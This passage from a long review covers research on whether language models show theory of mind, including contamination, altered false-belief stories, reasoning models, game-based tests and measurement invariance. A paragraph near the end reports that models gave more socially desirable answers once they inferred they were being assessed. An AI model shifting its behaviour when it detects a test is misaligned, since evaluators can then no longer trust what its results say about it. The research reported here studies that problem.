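Holl-Etten and colleagues obtained much better faux pas results from GPT-4 in November 2023. They instructed it to choose the most likely answer and to put itself in the characters' shoes, and they recorded expressions of uncertainty separately instead of marking them wrong. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent in both English and German, close to the 95 per cent that adults scored in an earlier study. GPT-3.5 scored 84 per cent in English and 80 per cent in German. These results fit the view that GPT-4 did worse earlier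 because it often didn't commit to an answer. But Holl-Etten and colleagues used the adult version of the test, which has different questions, and their scores came only from stories that contain a faux pas. Even with the new instructions, 42 per cent of GPT-4's answers in German contained a word such as "maybe".

### Test items in the training data

The Sally-Anne test, the Strange Stories and the faux pas test are publicly available, some with model answers. A language model's training text may therefore contain test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) attributes most of the models' success on false-belief tests to contamination. Keller and Eisenmann mention the same criticism of Strachan and colleagues' results.

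A model that has only memorised the published stories should do worse on new ones. Strachan and colleagues wrote new items for all four published tests in their set, keeping the logic but changing the characters and events. GPT-4's scores on the new and published items did not differ significantly on the faux pas, hinting and Strange Stories tests. All the models were nearly perfect on the new false-belief stories, and LLaMA2-70B did better on the new hinting items than on the published ones. GPT-3.5 did worse on the new faux pas stories, but it scored so badly on the published ones that it can hardly have memorised the answers.

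Testing models in other languages is a further check on whether they have memorised the answers. Holl-Etten and colleagues gave the models the Story Comprehension Test, in which people explain why a character said or did something. GPT-4 scored 89 per cent in German but 64 per cent in English, the test's original language. Memorised answers would have produced a higher score in English.

Memorised wording therefore explains little of GPT-4's success, but the model could still have learned the structure of false-belief stories, in which the correct answer is usually the original location. Strachan and colleagues' control stories don't rule out this shortcut. In these stories, the second character moves a different object, so the first character's object stays in its original place. A model that always named the place where the first character put the object would get every false-belief and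 control story right.

Another check is to keep only the concept being tested and change everything else. Van Duijn and colleagues did this in two steps, first changing names and objects and then writing a completely new scenario. On the Strange Stories, this made almost no difference to the larger models. But on the new second-order false-belief scenario, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both fell well below the children, who had also done badly. The models' success on the familiar version did not carry over to that scenario, but one new scenario is not enough to estimate how they would do on second-order stories in general.

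*ToMBench* (2024), a much larger test, consists of newly written questions covering eight kinds of task. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 75.3 per cent, and people scored 85.4 per cent, but GPT-4 did better than people on false belief. *ToMBench* attributes this partly to how similar the false-belief stories are to one another.

### Changing the story so that the answer changes

To test whether a model relies on the structure of the old stories, researchers make a small change that reverses the right answer. New stories with the same structure can't test this. GPT-3.5 had passed one of Kosinski's stories, about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see what is inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", giving that word a probability of 99 per cent.

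In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the correct answer is "popcorn". GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent. Ullman made three other changes to this story and four to a story in which John leaves a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out.

| Change | What a mindreader should answer | GPT-3.5's answer and its probability, February 2023 |
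|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam can't read | The label gives no reason to say chocolate | Chocolate, 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes it | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Box | Original container, 94% |
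| The cat is on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around | Box | Basket, 97% |
| Mark tells John by telephone that he will move the cat, and John believes him | Box | Basket, 97% |
| The question is about what Mark thinks | Box | Basket, 99% |

GPT-3.5 made an error about Mark even though he moved the cat himself. The model seems to have relied on a familiar pattern in which people look for things in the wrong place.

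The model's answers could also depend on irrelevant details. When Ullman asked it to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating in the transparent-bag story, it correctly favoured popcorn, at 58 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, it had wrongly answered chocolate because the prompt contained an extra space between two sentences.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. Suppose a machine answers a hundred simple multiplication problems correctly but can't multiply 213 by 261. It has probably memorised the small products rather than learned to multiply, even though it got 99 per cent of the questions right.

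This argument depends on people finding the altered stories easy. Strachan and colleagues tested this in November 2023 by giving altered false-belief stories to 757 people. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did badly, as in earlier work, but people also failed on half of the alterations. We can therefore learn little from a model's error on an altered story unless people get the same story right.

The models might also make mistakes about the physical situation rather than about beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Pi and others (2025), who found that many errors on Ullman's stories disappeared when the prompt spelled out the consequences of a change, for example that Sam can see what is in a transparent bag. This suggests that the models could often work out what Sam would believe once they were told she could see the popcorn. But in ordinary life people rarely spell out such facts, so a system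 that needs to be told them will still make mistakes about people.

Natalie Shapira and others ran a broader set of stress tests in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language. A survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, includes this work among studies in which small changes sharply lowered the models' scores. Researchers have tried using transparent containers and asking about the character who moved the object. For that character, the right answer is the new location, but models often name the old one. Shapira and others also wrote their own faux pas stories, on which GPT-3.5 scored 73 per cent and GPT-4 74 per cent in 2023. GPT-4 scored lower, about 60 per cent, on the published stories in the study by Strachan and colleagues. Although the scoring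 differed, this is another sign that contamination was not the main reason for GPT-4's successes.

Pang and colleagues, in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), recommend ruling out simpler explanations one at a time, as researchers do when studying animals. They note that Kosinski's control stories excluded some simple rules and suggest testing next for associative learning, in which a system links certain words or situations with certain answers.

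### Reasoning models

The models in most of these studies answered immediately. Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, have additional training in writing out intermediate steps before they answer. In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues reported how four reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini) did on the tests that van Duijn's team had used in 2023. They also tested Claude with its reasoning turned off.

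Every model except Grok-3-mini passed all the Sally-Anne stories. Grok-3-mini failed one second-order story. On the Strange Stories, every model got full marks for lies, pretence, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. GPT-5 also got full marks for sarcasm and double bluff. The lowest score on those two kinds of story was 0.67 out of 1, which Claude without reasoning got on double bluff.

The models lost some points for reasonable answers. In one story, a boy opens a kitchen cupboard and a bag of flour falls out and bursts. His father comes in and remarks on how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but answered that the father hadn't noticed the mess yet. In another story, a clever child playing hide-and-seek chooses the obvious hiding place. The expected explanation is a double bluff, but some models answered that it offered better cover. A human scorer might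 well hesitate to mark either answer wrong.

De Haan and colleagues also wrote new versions of Ullman's altered stories, because the originals had been online since 2023. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Five of the alterations had two questions each, for a maximum of 10 points. Claude scored 10 with reasoning and 7 without. DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini each scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5. These scores are far better than GPT-3.5's in 2023. But there was only one story per alteration, so the small differences between the reasoning models mean little.

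Nearly all the models failed two other alterations. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is out. In the other, Adu puts a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The expected answer is the new location, because Adu can see the flower when he comes back. GPT-5 received half marks for the transparent containers and zero for the chest and suitcase. The other models scored zero on both.

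These stories are weaker tests than they seem. They say that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, but not that he looks around the room, so a sensible reader could take the question to be about where he will look first as he walks in. Ullman's version of the second story did include the sentence "John looks around the room". De Haan and colleagues didn't give the new stories to people, so we don't know how many would give the expected answer.

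The researchers suggest that the models failed because they can't picture the scene, which agrees with the work of Pi and others. Another possibility is that the models mistook the story for a familiar test. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the chest-and-suitcase story a "classic false belief task", and it gave the classic answer. Adding a sentence to state that Adu can see the flower might help in either case, since it would supply the missing fact and make the story look less like the familiar test.

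De Haan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models are more robust (they find the right answer more consistently), not that they have a new form of theory of mind. Their best evidence is the comparison between Claude with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake would believe his own misleading label. When asked why, it reversed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys in the box himself. So it could evidently produce the right answer, but not reliably. They also cite work suggesting that reasoning training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions that its base model could already reach. But Claude with its reasoning turned off is not the base model, so the comparison can't show whether the training also added something new.

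Results on true beliefs are a reason for caution about the word "robust". De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and others published in 2025 for a reworded set of stories in the style of the Sally-Anne test:

| Model | False-belief questions correct | True-belief questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% |
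| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% |

o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but got nearly two-thirds of the true-belief questions wrong, a weakness that a test with only false-belief questions would not have revealed. Fabricius and colleagues pointed out that young children also pass false-belief tests and fail true-belief ones if they reason that anyone who didn't see an object being moved must be wrong. With more reasoning, o3-mini did better on false-belief questions and worse on true-belief ones, whereas o1's true-belief score rose from 37 per cent at low effort to 49 per cent at high effort. These models are older than GPT-5, and none of these studies reports the same comparison for newer ones.

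### Broader tests of newer models

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task, with 8,513 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English. The researchers asked each question five times with the answers in different orders, to keep a preference for a particular answer position from affecting the scores. The Llama-2 models from 2023 got between 45 and 55 per cent right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, got more than 80 per cent.

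Average accuracy was mostly between 90 and 100 per cent on tasks that had appeared in earlier tests of language models. Many of these tasks therefore have a ceiling effect for models, as the Strange Stories do for adults. Tasks that had not been used in such tests before were harder, and average accuracy was below 60 per cent on many of their questions. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a different format, in which models played strategic games.

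GPT-5.1 helped write the *CogToM* questions, and the researchers revised or removed some on which its answers differed from people's. This could have raised its score, but the effect on the ranking was probably small, because Qwen3-235B did about as well and had no part in writing the questions.

The models did worst on questions about perception, such as what someone sees from another position. Their median accuracy was about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four choices. They may therefore have been making the same kind of mistake repeatedly, perhaps by describing the scene from the wrong position. They also did badly on some tasks that are simple for people. Tong and colleagues compare this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines.

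Song and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini can solve many standard tests but that small changes to the tests still disrupt their reasoning. The two papers they cite as evidence of this disruption date from 2023 and 2024, before GPT-5. More recent results from de Haan and colleagues suggest that newer models handle most of Ullman's changes, and that the remaining errors are mostly about what a character can see. To check this, researchers would need to tell the same models explicitly that the character looks at the object, and give the same stories to people.

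## Tests in which models must use what others believe

Someone who realises that a colleague hasn't heard about a cancelled meeting can say so when asked, which psychologists call explicit theory of mind. They can also use that knowledge to predict that the colleague will turn up, or to decide to phone and warn them, which is called applied theory of mind. The Director task, with its partly hidden shelves, tests applied theory of mind in people. A language model that can state what a character believes may still fail to use that belief when it predicts what the character will do or when it has to act itself.

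### Mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested models on two-sentence stories about everyday situations. In one, the crisps inside a can of Pringles have gone mouldy, and a supermarket shopper called Mary takes the can to the till. Three questions follow each story:

- Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
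- Judgement: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer that shoppers can't see into a closed can. The model has also read about the mould, so it has to keep Mary's view separate from the facts it was given, as the non-merging criterion requires.

Language models wrote 3,600 such stories about ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden flaws and phones that other people can't unlock. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 stories that all three human checkers accepted on every point. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the larger models. A model that guessed would get 50 per cent.

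| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Llama-3.1-405B's score of 10 per cent is too low to come from guessing. It called the character's action unreasonable nine times out of ten, apparently because it judged characters by what the story stated rather than by what they could have known. The last three models in the table, which are reasoning models, did better on judgement. But GPT-5, the newest, did worse than o1-preview on both applied questions.

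"Reasonable" is ambiguous, and buying mouldy crisps is a bad result even for someone who couldn't have known. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, but no score exceeded 30 per cent. People also answered the questions for 50 of the stories, and their accuracy fell much less from one question to the next than the models' did. Most people therefore seem to take the question as intended.

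A more serious problem is that the character is unaware in every story. The right answer to the first question is always "no", so a model that always answered "no" would get full marks on it. The very small Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8 per cent on mental states, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1. This is hard to explain unless answering habits affect the scores. Gu and colleagues use only false beliefs for the same reason as the Sally-Anne test does, but adding matched stories in which Mary finds out about the mould would show whether a model's answers depend on what she knows.

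Asking models to think step by step helped less than one might expect. In one story, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o reasoned that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would worry about safety and call animal control. It did not consider whether the neighbour knew about the snake. When the prompt also told models to think about what each person was aware of, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude-3.5-Sonnet all scored at least 87 per cent on behaviour and 77 per cent on judgement.

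### Missing ability or unused ability

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) considers two explanations for results like these. Models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to its consequences, or they may have it but not use it reliably unless something prompts them to.

They gave the same test to three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised mental states 99.4 per cent of the time, but it predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time and got 26.2 per cent of the judgements right. Its overall score of 51.5 per cent looks like guessing, although none of the three separate scores is near 50.

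Saxena and colleagues then reminded the model of the character's mental state before asking the other questions. Behaviour prediction rose to 63.2 per cent, closing about half of the gap, and the overall score rose to 65.5 per cent. If recognition stayed at about 99 per cent, judgement must have reached only about 34 per cent, still worse than guessing.

The improvement suggests that the model could make many of these predictions but usually didn't. However, the reminder also helps by supplying the first step and hinting that awareness matters. When the researchers instead showed the model an answered question from the same kind of situation, behaviour prediction rose to 66.0 per cent but judgement fell to 14.0 per cent, so the example did not teach the model a general ability to apply beliefs. Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting explicit and applied scores separately, with a separate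 score for each kind of applied question.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. For the same Llama model, Gu and colleagues reported 88.1 per cent on mental states, 38.5 on behaviour and 54.6 on judgement. Their results may differ from those of Saxena and colleagues because Gu and colleagues had the model generate an answer, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the candidate answers. On OpenToM, another test that Saxena and colleagues used, the three models' gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points. But OpenToM's explicit questions are about characters' attitudes and its applied questions are about beliefs, so the two sets are less comparable than the three questions about Mary.

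The models in this study had between 7 and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than the leading models have. GPT-5, a frontier model from August 2025, still had a gap of 34 points between its scores for mental states and behaviour, as the table shows. Neither study tested models released in 2026.

### Adapting to a partner

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who predicts a partner's move will also act on the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for language models, so tests should make the models interact with partners rather than only predict their behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the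 same problem the "knowing-doing gap".

Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is always paper. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Riemer and colleagues measured how much a player lost by not playing perfectly:

regret per round = (points for perfect play − points earned) / number of rounds

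A perfect player earns 1 point per round and a random player averages 0, so the random player's regret is about 1.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2-70B almost always predicted the opponent's move, yet played hardly better than chance.

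Game theory does justify choosing evenly among the three moves, since no opponent can exploit that strategy. Riemer and colleagues accept that this is the right way to play when every player is a perfectly rational AI system. But language models mostly deal with people, who have habits and make mistakes, and a player who ignores those habits gives up points. The researchers therefore want tests to include varied partners. They propose judging a game by how much a player loses by using the best strategy for one partner when playing with a different one. If the loss is zero, the game doesn't test adaptation. They suggest cooperative games such as Hanabi and Codenames, in which players must consider what their partners know.

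Games also test skills that have little to do with other minds, as Riemer and colleagues' own results show. The simple learning program in the table learns which moves earn points and has no representation of anyone's beliefs, yet it beat every language model in that experiment. In another experiment, the researchers told Llama-3-70B what the opponent's next move would be. Its regret was still 0.24, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed getting the most points. The model had nothing to infer about the opponent, so these errors can't be failures of mindreading. Riemer and colleagues attribute them to difficulty reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds.

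Conversely, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07 against the same kind of opponent, although it predicted just 64 per cent of the moves. Riemer and colleagues say that such a system has functional theory of mind, because they define the ability by what it achieves. That definition makes sense for someone who wants to know whether an AI assistant will adapt to its users, but it doesn't meet the mentalizing criterion, which requires that a simpler process not be enough to pass.

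### Inferring how deeply a player reasons

If players can play well by learning from reward, researchers can try to detect that learning in their choices. Sohail and colleagues compared the choices of 251 people and 2,099 model agents with those of several kinds of simulated player. Each agent was a separate run of DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. The 67 people in this game believed that the employer was another person, but people and models all played 150 rounds against the same program. It estimated how often the employee worked, took account of what the employee probably expected it to do, and added some randomness. The basic way to update such an estimate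 is

new estimate = old estimate + η × (what happened − old estimate)

where what happened is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if not. The program's η was 0.3. If it expected the employee to work with a probability of 0.50 and the employee did work, this rule would raise the estimate to 0.65.

The researchers fitted four kinds of simulated player to the choices. The first chooses with fixed probabilities and never learns. The second repeats whatever has been rewarded, without representing the employer. The third predicts the employer's moves from its past ones. The fourth, the most sophisticated, also anticipates how its own moves will change what the employer expects. This player best fit both people's choices and GPT-5's.

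Sohail and colleagues also asked every model except GPT-5 to predict the employer's choice before each move. The table shows the average payoffs. People averaged about 27.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 with the extra request, did about as well as people. With the request, Gemini's payoff rose by more than half, even though its predictions were right less often than chance. The request may have helped mainly by making the models vary their choices. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked in nearly 99 per cent of rounds, which an employer that keeps count can easily exploit. Groups that switched more often also earned more (a correlation of 0.74 across eight groups), but a player could do both without understanding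 the employer any better.

The simulated player that best fits a model's choices can still describe its behaviour poorly. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek's choices best fitted a player that repeats choices that were rewarded, but a simulation of that player chose to work in 66 per cent of rounds, compared with 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek. The simulation for GPT-5 chose to work as often as GPT-5 did, but switched choices in 43 per cent of rounds, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5.

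In rock-paper-scissors, the opponents reasoned at three levels. A level-0 opponent doesn't reason about the player's thinking. A level-1 opponent expects the player to keep favouring the same moves, so if the player often chooses rock, it plays paper. A level-2 opponent assumes the player is tracking its moves in the same way. If it has often played scissors, it expects the player to choose rock, so it plays paper. To beat each opponent, a player has to reason one level deeper than the opponent.

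GPT-5 earned more than people against all three opponents. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. Sohail and colleagues used another computational model to estimate, round by round, which level each player thought the opponent was using. GPT-5 mostly reasoned one level above its opponent at all three levels, while people clearly did so only against the simplest opponent. These estimates leave out the 45 per cent of rounds in which no level was more likely than not. Players who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher, so the inferred depth of reasoning explains little about who won.

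GPT-5's advantage over people also comes partly from different conditions. Each prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. The large number of agents adds less evidence than it seems to, because many runs of one model are more like one person playing many times than many different people.

### Asking, telling and passing

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) presents each scenario as a separate request, so a model has no earlier rounds to learn from. In one scenario, the model's teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room. An opponent then moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. The teammate will have to say what is in the bag, and a correct answer earns the team a point. The model can give up half a point to tell or ask someone something, or it can pass and lose nothing. The best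 move is to tell the teammate about the ball. If the teammate had watched the swap, the model should pass.

Ackerman tested whether 28 models and ten people could recognise their own ignorance, recognise a teammate's ignorance, tell true beliefs from false ones, and tell teammates from opponents. When models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the four tasks. Some newer models matched people on the three tasks about others, but none did much better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all four. Ackerman notes that children also recognise their own ignorance relatively late, after the age of five.

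In the scenarios about the player's own ignorance, the answer Ackerman counts as correct may not be the best choice. The player sees a stapler go into the bag and then leaves while others stay in the room. Ackerman counts asking the teammate as correct, because someone may have changed the contents. Asking guarantees the team half a point. Passing and then answering "stapler" earns p points on average, where p is the probability that the stapler is still there. So asking is better only if p is below 0.5, and the player isn't told p. But the payoffs can't fully explain the models' low scores, because six models also averaged only 61.5 per cent when Ackerman simply asked about their own knowledge.

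The same six models named the content of a teammate's false belief 99.7 per cent of the time. But in the game itself, the models in Ackerman's follow-up experiments chose correctly only 64.3 per cent of the time when they had to distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Without written reasoning, models often paid to tell teammates things the teammates already believed. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, accuracy rose to 97.4 per cent, so the models' main difficulty was keeping track of beliefs while deciding. They still chose correctly only 76.6 per cent of the time when they had to distinguish teammates from opponents, which suggests some weakness in strategy as well. Llama-3-70B, by contrast, had difficulty choosing a response, because it continued to make mistakes after Riemer and colleagues told it the opponent's move.

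Ackerman also made the scenarios longer. For models that answered without reasoning, adding events that changed nobody's knowledge had little consistent effect on accuracy, but adding changes in what someone knew or believed lowered it. This is some evidence that the models were keeping track of knowledge and not just reacting to the length of the story.

### Finding the cause of a failure

More realistic tasks make failures harder to interpret. *EnactToM* (2026) tested agents that had to coordinate in a simulated environment and decide whom to inform and when. On the hard tasks, seven frontier models answered an average of 45.0 per cent of questions about beliefs correctly, but none succeeded in all three attempts at any task. This measure is strict. Gemini-Pro succeeded in 6.7 per cent of individual attempts, and at that rate it would succeed three times in a row only about 3 times in 10,000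 if attempts were independent. However, even its success rate on individual attempts was far below its score on the belief questions, which was 63.3 per cent.

An agent can fail such a task because it misjudges what a partner knows, because it misuses a tool, or because the system gives agents a poor way to communicate. *ToMAS* (2026) therefore does not count every breakdown in coordination as a failure of theory of mind. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) narrows down the cause by decoding a model's beliefs about hidden features of a game from its internal activity. In three families of open models, it found two kinds of error that a player's score alone would not distinguish. Some errors arose because the models' beliefs did not match the true state of the game, and others because the models did not turn their beliefs into good moves.

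## Whether a model's score means what a child's score means

If a language model and an eight-year-old both score 14 out of 20 on the Strange Stories, they may differ in how well they understand other minds. The child may have lost points by forgetting details or writing very short answers, problems that models rarely have. The model may have gained points because its training text contained similar stories. To compare the two scores, researchers have to know which of the tests' weaknesses also affect models, and which problems arise only when models take the tests.

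### The human problems, applied to models

| Problem in people | With a model | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling effects | Worse on published tests, but easier to fix | Recent models get nearly everything right on many standard tasks, but researchers can add harder items without tiring the test taker. |
| Few items | Better | A model can answer thousands of questions, though a hundred variations on one story are less informative than a hundred different stories. |
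| Dependence on language | Different | A recent model rarely lacks vocabulary, but it learns about the scene only through text, so the choice of words can hint at an answer. |
| Weak agreement among tests | Different | Larger models tend to do better on everything, so tests can agree closely without measuring the same ability. |
| Missing links to real outcomes | Worse so far, but easier to study | Models often state a belief correctly and then fail to use it, but researchers can observe the same model in as many situations as they like. |
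| Simpler routes to the answer | Worse | A model has learned from far more text than any child, so it has more patterns that could lead to the right answer. |

When researchers turn an acted scene into text, the wording can affect the answer. Hu and colleagues point out that people usually mention things for a reason, so every detail in a written story seems relevant. In one test item, a hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labelled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so she should expect audio. But a model may answer "video" because the word "confusingly" suggests that someone in the story will be confused, a hint that a child watching the scene would not get.

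*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that better language understanding did not always bring better theory-of-mind performance. On false-belief questions with two possible answers, every model tested averaged below 0.6, and guessing would score about 0.5.

Agreement among tests needs a stricter check in models than in children. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, warn that correlations between tests may reflect only model size and the amount of training data. If false-belief scores across fifty models correlate at 0.8 with both faux pas scores and chemistry scores, the correlation with faux pas scores is poor evidence of a shared ability to understand minds. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the standards of convergent and discriminant validity to tests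 of models.

Hu and colleagues illustrate a simpler route to the correct answer with a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites results suggesting that models may be able to solve current tests without simulating mental states as people do. One advantage of testing models is that researchers can swap the two rooms and ask again in a new chat, where the model has no memory of the first version.

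### Problems special to models

Hu and colleagues describe "training away", a problem related to contamination. Researchers publish the questions that a model gets wrong, the company trains the model on them, and the model then passes. It seems to have become better at understanding minds, but it may have learned only those answers. Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models whose parameters no longer change, so that researchers can be sure any later improvement comes from changes to the questions or the prompt.

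Wording is a second problem. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends checking whether scores stay the same across repeated runs, equivalent wordings, and different settings and versions of the model. Relabelling "Case 1" as "(A)", for example, has changed models' moral judgements. Lin also cites a test on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. The second example is less clear, because an object on a box is visible, which may change the right answer. It shows that GPT-4 missed a relevant fact, whereas the new label should have made no difference.

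It is also unclear who the test takers are. Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a defined population, such as British children aged 8 to 13. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but that many of them derive from a few originals. Running one model many times doesn't solve this. If researchers run each of several models *m* times, for *N* runs in total, the number of independent observations is roughly

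effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between models. Suppose they run ten models 100 times each and ρ is 0.5. The 1,000 runs are then worth about 1,000 / 50.5, or 20 independent observations. More runs give a better estimate of each model's score but say little about models in general.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave more socially desirable answers to personality questions once they had seen enough questions to infer that they were being assessed. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the shift was as large as 1.2 standard deviations and was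 larger in more capable models.

Children know when an adult is testing them, but unlike models, they have not read the research on the tests. Recognizing a mindreading test can raise or lower a model's score. In the study by de Haan and colleagues, Claude may have failed an altered story because it mistook the story for the familiar test. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that models may use what they know about beliefs only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. If so, standard tests overestimate how often a model will consider people's beliefs in ordinary conversation.

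### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar question whenever they give a test to a new group, such as children in another country. They require measurement invariance, which means that test takers with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Formally,

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X is the score, ξ the underlying ability, g the group and F the distribution of scores. Once we know someone's ability, knowing their group should tell us nothing more about their likely score. The 2016 study by Devine and Hughes found this for boys and girls, so researchers could take a difference in their totals as a difference in ability.

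Researchers usually test for invariance with a model of each item:

score on item i = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + error

The loading, λ, is how steeply the score rises with ability. The intercept, α, is the expected score at an ability of zero. Configural invariance, the weakest form of measurement invariance, requires the same items to belong to the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well.

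Lin argues that nobody should compare the average scores of people and models without scalar invariance. For items scored in steps, such as 0, 1 or 2 points, the equivalent is equal thresholds, the levels of ability at which a test taker moves up a point. The formula shows why. If the loadings are equal but the intercepts are not, then on any item

difference in average scores = (α for models − α for children) + λ × (difference in average ability)

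A model can therefore outscore children with no more ability than they have, because of the first term alone.

The faux pas results described earlier include likely examples of both kinds of failure. GPT-4's reluctance to commit to an answer would lower the intercept. LLaMA2-70B found a faux pas in every new story. If every member of a group did this, they would all get full marks on stories that contain a faux pas, whatever their ability. The loading would then be zero, and the scores would not show who understood the stories.

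### Age equivalents

To give a model an "age", researchers find the age at which the average child gets the same score. This works only if a model and a child with the same score have the same ability. Suppose five-year-olds average 8 out of 20 on a test, the average rises by two points a year, and children of every age lose four points by forgetting parts of the stories. A model with the mindreading ability of an average five-year-old, but no trouble remembering the stories, would score 12, so researchers would give it an age of seven.

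Published results show how unreliable it is to assign a model a child's age. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-3.5 at the level of a nine-year-old on false-belief tasks and the newer GPT-4 at the level of a six- or seven-year-old. GPT-4 was the better model, but Kosinski had introduced much stricter controls before testing it. The survey also warns that structured tasks may overstate models' social reasoning.

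Reporting a model's score as a child's age also implies abilities that the test doesn't measure. A typical seven-year-old who passes a second-order story can probably also notice when a friend feels left out, because these abilities tend to develop together in children, but a model could have one without the other. Even if a false-belief test measured the same ability in the same way in children and models, the age would apply only to that ability.

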